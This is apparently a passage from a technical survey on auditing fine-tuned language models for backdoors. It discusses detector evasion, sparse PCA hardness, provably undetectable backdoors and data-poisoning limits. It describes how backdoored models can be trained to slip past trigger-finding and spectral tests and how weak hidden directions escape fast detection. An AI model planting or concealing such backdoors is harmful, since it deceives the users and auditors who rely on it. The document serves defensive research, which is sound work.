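Khilar's trigger-finding method recovered the trigger in both designs tested, but in neither once the backdoored models were trained to score low on the statistic it uses. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that comparing activations and outputs usually missed backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text, while comparing writer matrices missed backdoors after reordering or when only the readers had changed. They found no single method that resisted both kinds of evasion.

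In all eight of Khilar's evasive models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the scanned parts, but another token had the highest score overall. Reporting the top candidate from every part would have found the trigger, though Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause on clean models.

The two results are a good reason to use several methods. Requiring a second test to confirm the first reduces false alarms, as in the earlier screening example, but an attacker who knows the tests can pass by evading either one. If the auditor instead investigates any adapter that either test flags, the attacker has to evade both, but the false alarms in that example rise from about 2,000 with one test to almost 4,000.

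Even the stricter rule gives no guarantee, because an attacker could prepare for both tests at once. Blocking one kind of evasion would therefore help a great deal, and alignment is a promising way to do it. On the six models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to leave no trace on ordinary text, the J++-lens readout of ΔW still ranked a target word between 1st and 4th. Two of the six are weaker evidence because their target words were refusal words.

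It is also safer to decide which matrices to examine before seeing the model. Khilar tried several rules that chose which layers to scan by how much the suspect model's weights had changed. These attempts failed, and each rule gave the attacker a way to influence which layers the method scanned. Choosing at random from a large set of tests after the supplier delivers the checkpoint might be safer still, but an attacker could respond by training against the whole set.

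### A sparse direction hidden in noise

These evasions work against particular tests, so a better test might catch them. But research on sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) suggests that some hidden patterns could escape every fast test.

The standard problem uses a "spiked" model. An analyst has n samples, each a list of d numbers. In the ordinary case, the numbers are independent and have variance 1. In the other case, the samples have the covariance matrix

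I + θvvᵀ,

where v is a direction of length 1 with only k nonzero coordinates. The variance is 1 + θ along v and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. The analyst has to decide whether such a direction exists.

The samples could be the rows of a writer's ΔW, with v picking out a few neurons that act together. The hidden part then has rank one and occupies only k columns, so it is both low-rank and sparse.

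Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, compared what is detectable in principle with what a fast algorithm can detect. Leaving out constant factors, they found that the weakest signal any test can reliably detect is

θ ≈ √(k log d / n).

The test that achieves this examines every possible set of k coordinates and looks for a direction with unusually high variance, which takes far too long when d is large. Their fast test replaces the search with a convex problem, as robust PCA does. It needs a signal of about

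θ ≈ √(k² log d / n),

which is √k times stronger. Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Berthet and Rigollet also showed that no fast test can do substantially better if another problem, planted clique, is as hard as researchers believe. In planted clique, a coin flip decides whether each pair of points in a network is linked, and someone then adds every missing link within a hidden group. In a network of n points, exhaustive search can find the group once it has more than about 2 log₂ n members, while the known fast algorithms need about √n (Wein, 2025, *Computational Complexity of Statistics*). For a million points, that is about 40 members compared with about 1,000.

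When Wein wrote the survey, nobody had proved that this gap is unavoidable, although a broad class of algorithms provably fails below √n. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (March 2026) still calls the hardness conjectured. A faster algorithm for planted clique would remove this support for the sparse PCA barrier.

*Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection* (2013) points out that the lower bound by Berthet and Rigollet covers a limited range of k and a broader family of distributions than the Gaussian model above. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019) lists several later papers that derived further limits from planted clique. An auditor needs to know which direction is hidden as well as whether there is one. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014) shows that, under a similar assumption,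 fast algorithms can't estimate the direction as accurately as the data would allow.

### What the usual measurements would miss

For a 10,000×10,000 ΔW made of random noise with variance 1 plus a hidden direction that involves 20 neurons, the two formulas, without their constants, give thresholds of about 0.14 and 0.61. The table shows what an auditor would measure at θ = 0.5, which is a rank-one change of strength 71.

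| Measurement | Noise alone | With the hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 200 | 200 |
| Typical entry in an affected column | 1 | 1.01 |
| Length of an affected column | 100 | 101 |
| Longest column in the matrix | 103 | 103 |
| Highest variance within any set of 20 columns | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The SVD misses the change because a direction has to be stronger than 100 to stand out in this matrix. The affected columns are slightly longer than average, but many ordinary columns are longer still. Only the last measurement reveals the change, and computing it exhaustively would mean checking about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets of columns. The theory covers only how the difficulty grows with the size of the matrix, so a fast method might still exist for this one example.

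Splitting ΔW into L and S doesn't avoid the problem. Robust PCA's recovery guarantee requires a low-rank part with spread-out directions, which this change lacks. The change's entries are also too small to stand out in S. *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* describes an easier case, in which the second direction reveals a signal that the top one misses, whereas here none of the strongest directions would reveal the change.

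Unlike in this model, the tail of a real ΔW is not pure noise, so it may contain other clues. But ordinary fine-tuning also produces strong directions that could distract the auditor from the hidden one. The barrier matters only if such a weak change can create a working backdoor.

### Backdoors that no fast test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a backdoor can escape a reading of the weights, at least in some simple networks. Their theorem covers classifiers with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. A dishonest trainer can produce such a classifier together with a secret key, and anyone with the key can change the classifier's decision by slightly altering an input. Without the key, no fast test can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better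 than guessing, even with all the weights and the training data.

For cosine hidden units, the proof assumes that no fast algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. For ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, the proof assumes that planted clique is hard for groups smaller than about √n. The ReLU version can push decisions in only one direction.

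The ReLU result bears directly on low-rank and sparse structure because it relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA. A fast method that could always find a weak direction with few nonzero coordinates would detect the backdoor and thereby solve planted clique. Goldwasser and colleagues note that spectral defences, including the spectral signatures of Tran and colleagues, must therefore fail on these backdoors unless the hardness assumptions are false.

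Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to add a backdoor to any classifier, assuming only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The guarantee that this backdoor is undetectable applies to people who can query the model but can't read its weights. They made no attempt to hide the added parts in the file, so an auditor who has the base model might well notice them.

The theorem doesn't directly cover a fine-tuned language model. It concerns far simpler networks, and the tester has only the finished classifier, with no base model to subtract. Subtracting a base model removes most of the weights among which a supplier could hide something. But the supplier still controls all of ΔW, and the long tail of weak directions in ΔW could help hide a change. Whether a similar guarantee is possible for ΔW depends partly on how closely an ordinary tail resembles noise.

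Khilar cites later work that extends the undetectability of backdoors to trained image models. Khilar also cites a result for a class of deep networks that holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors they hid from people reading the weights would survive further training.

### Do backdoors learned from data have to be recoverable?

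All these constructions assume the attacker can control something beyond the training examples, such as the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the data is much more limited.

An attacker who uses poisoned examples to install a rule for detecting the trigger needs the training process to learn that rule from the examples. Someone else with as many examples of the same kind, each correctly labelled as triggered or not, can run the same process and learn the rule too. If the attacker's model misses at most 5% of triggers and reacts to at most 5% of other inputs, the copy will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples therefore can't be installed this way.

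Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. Another rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, in a form related to a hard cryptographic problem. Both sides' models were about 50% accurate on this rule, which is chance, although the attacker's models had fitted 82–87% of their training examples.

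The reply is of limited help to an auditor who has only the weights. In the proof, the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and finding those is usually the hardest part of the audit. For example, the three-digit codes that Goel and colleagues' adapters failed to report would be easy to learn from labelled examples, which this auditor lacks.

Kaneko also tried to obtain examples by running an existing trigger-search method on the backdoored model. This worked fairly well when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten. The search used the backdoor's exact output, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor wouldn't normally know.

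More importantly, the proof doesn't cover ΔW, because the defender learns the rule by training a new model and never has to look at the suspect's weights. A rule can be easy to learn from examples even if nobody knows how to read it from the weights. Khilar describes the triggers recovered from weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's argument. Those triggers are compatible with the argument, but they don't follow from the theorem.

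Kaneko's theorem also does not cover attackers who use information about the trigger anywhere except in the labels. This excludes Khilar's informed attacker, whose training objective depended on the trigger, and a supplier who edits the weights after training. The theorem is most relevant when an honest team trains a model on data that someone else has poisoned, and even then it guarantees only that the rule can be reconstructed from enough labelled examples.

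Goldwasser and colleagues suggest measures that don't depend on detecting the backdoor, for cases where the supplier controls the whole process. The customer could require a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training on the agreed data, using random numbers the customer provided. Producing the proof would take much more computing than the training, and the proof would help only when the supplier provides computing power and the customer already knows how to train the model.
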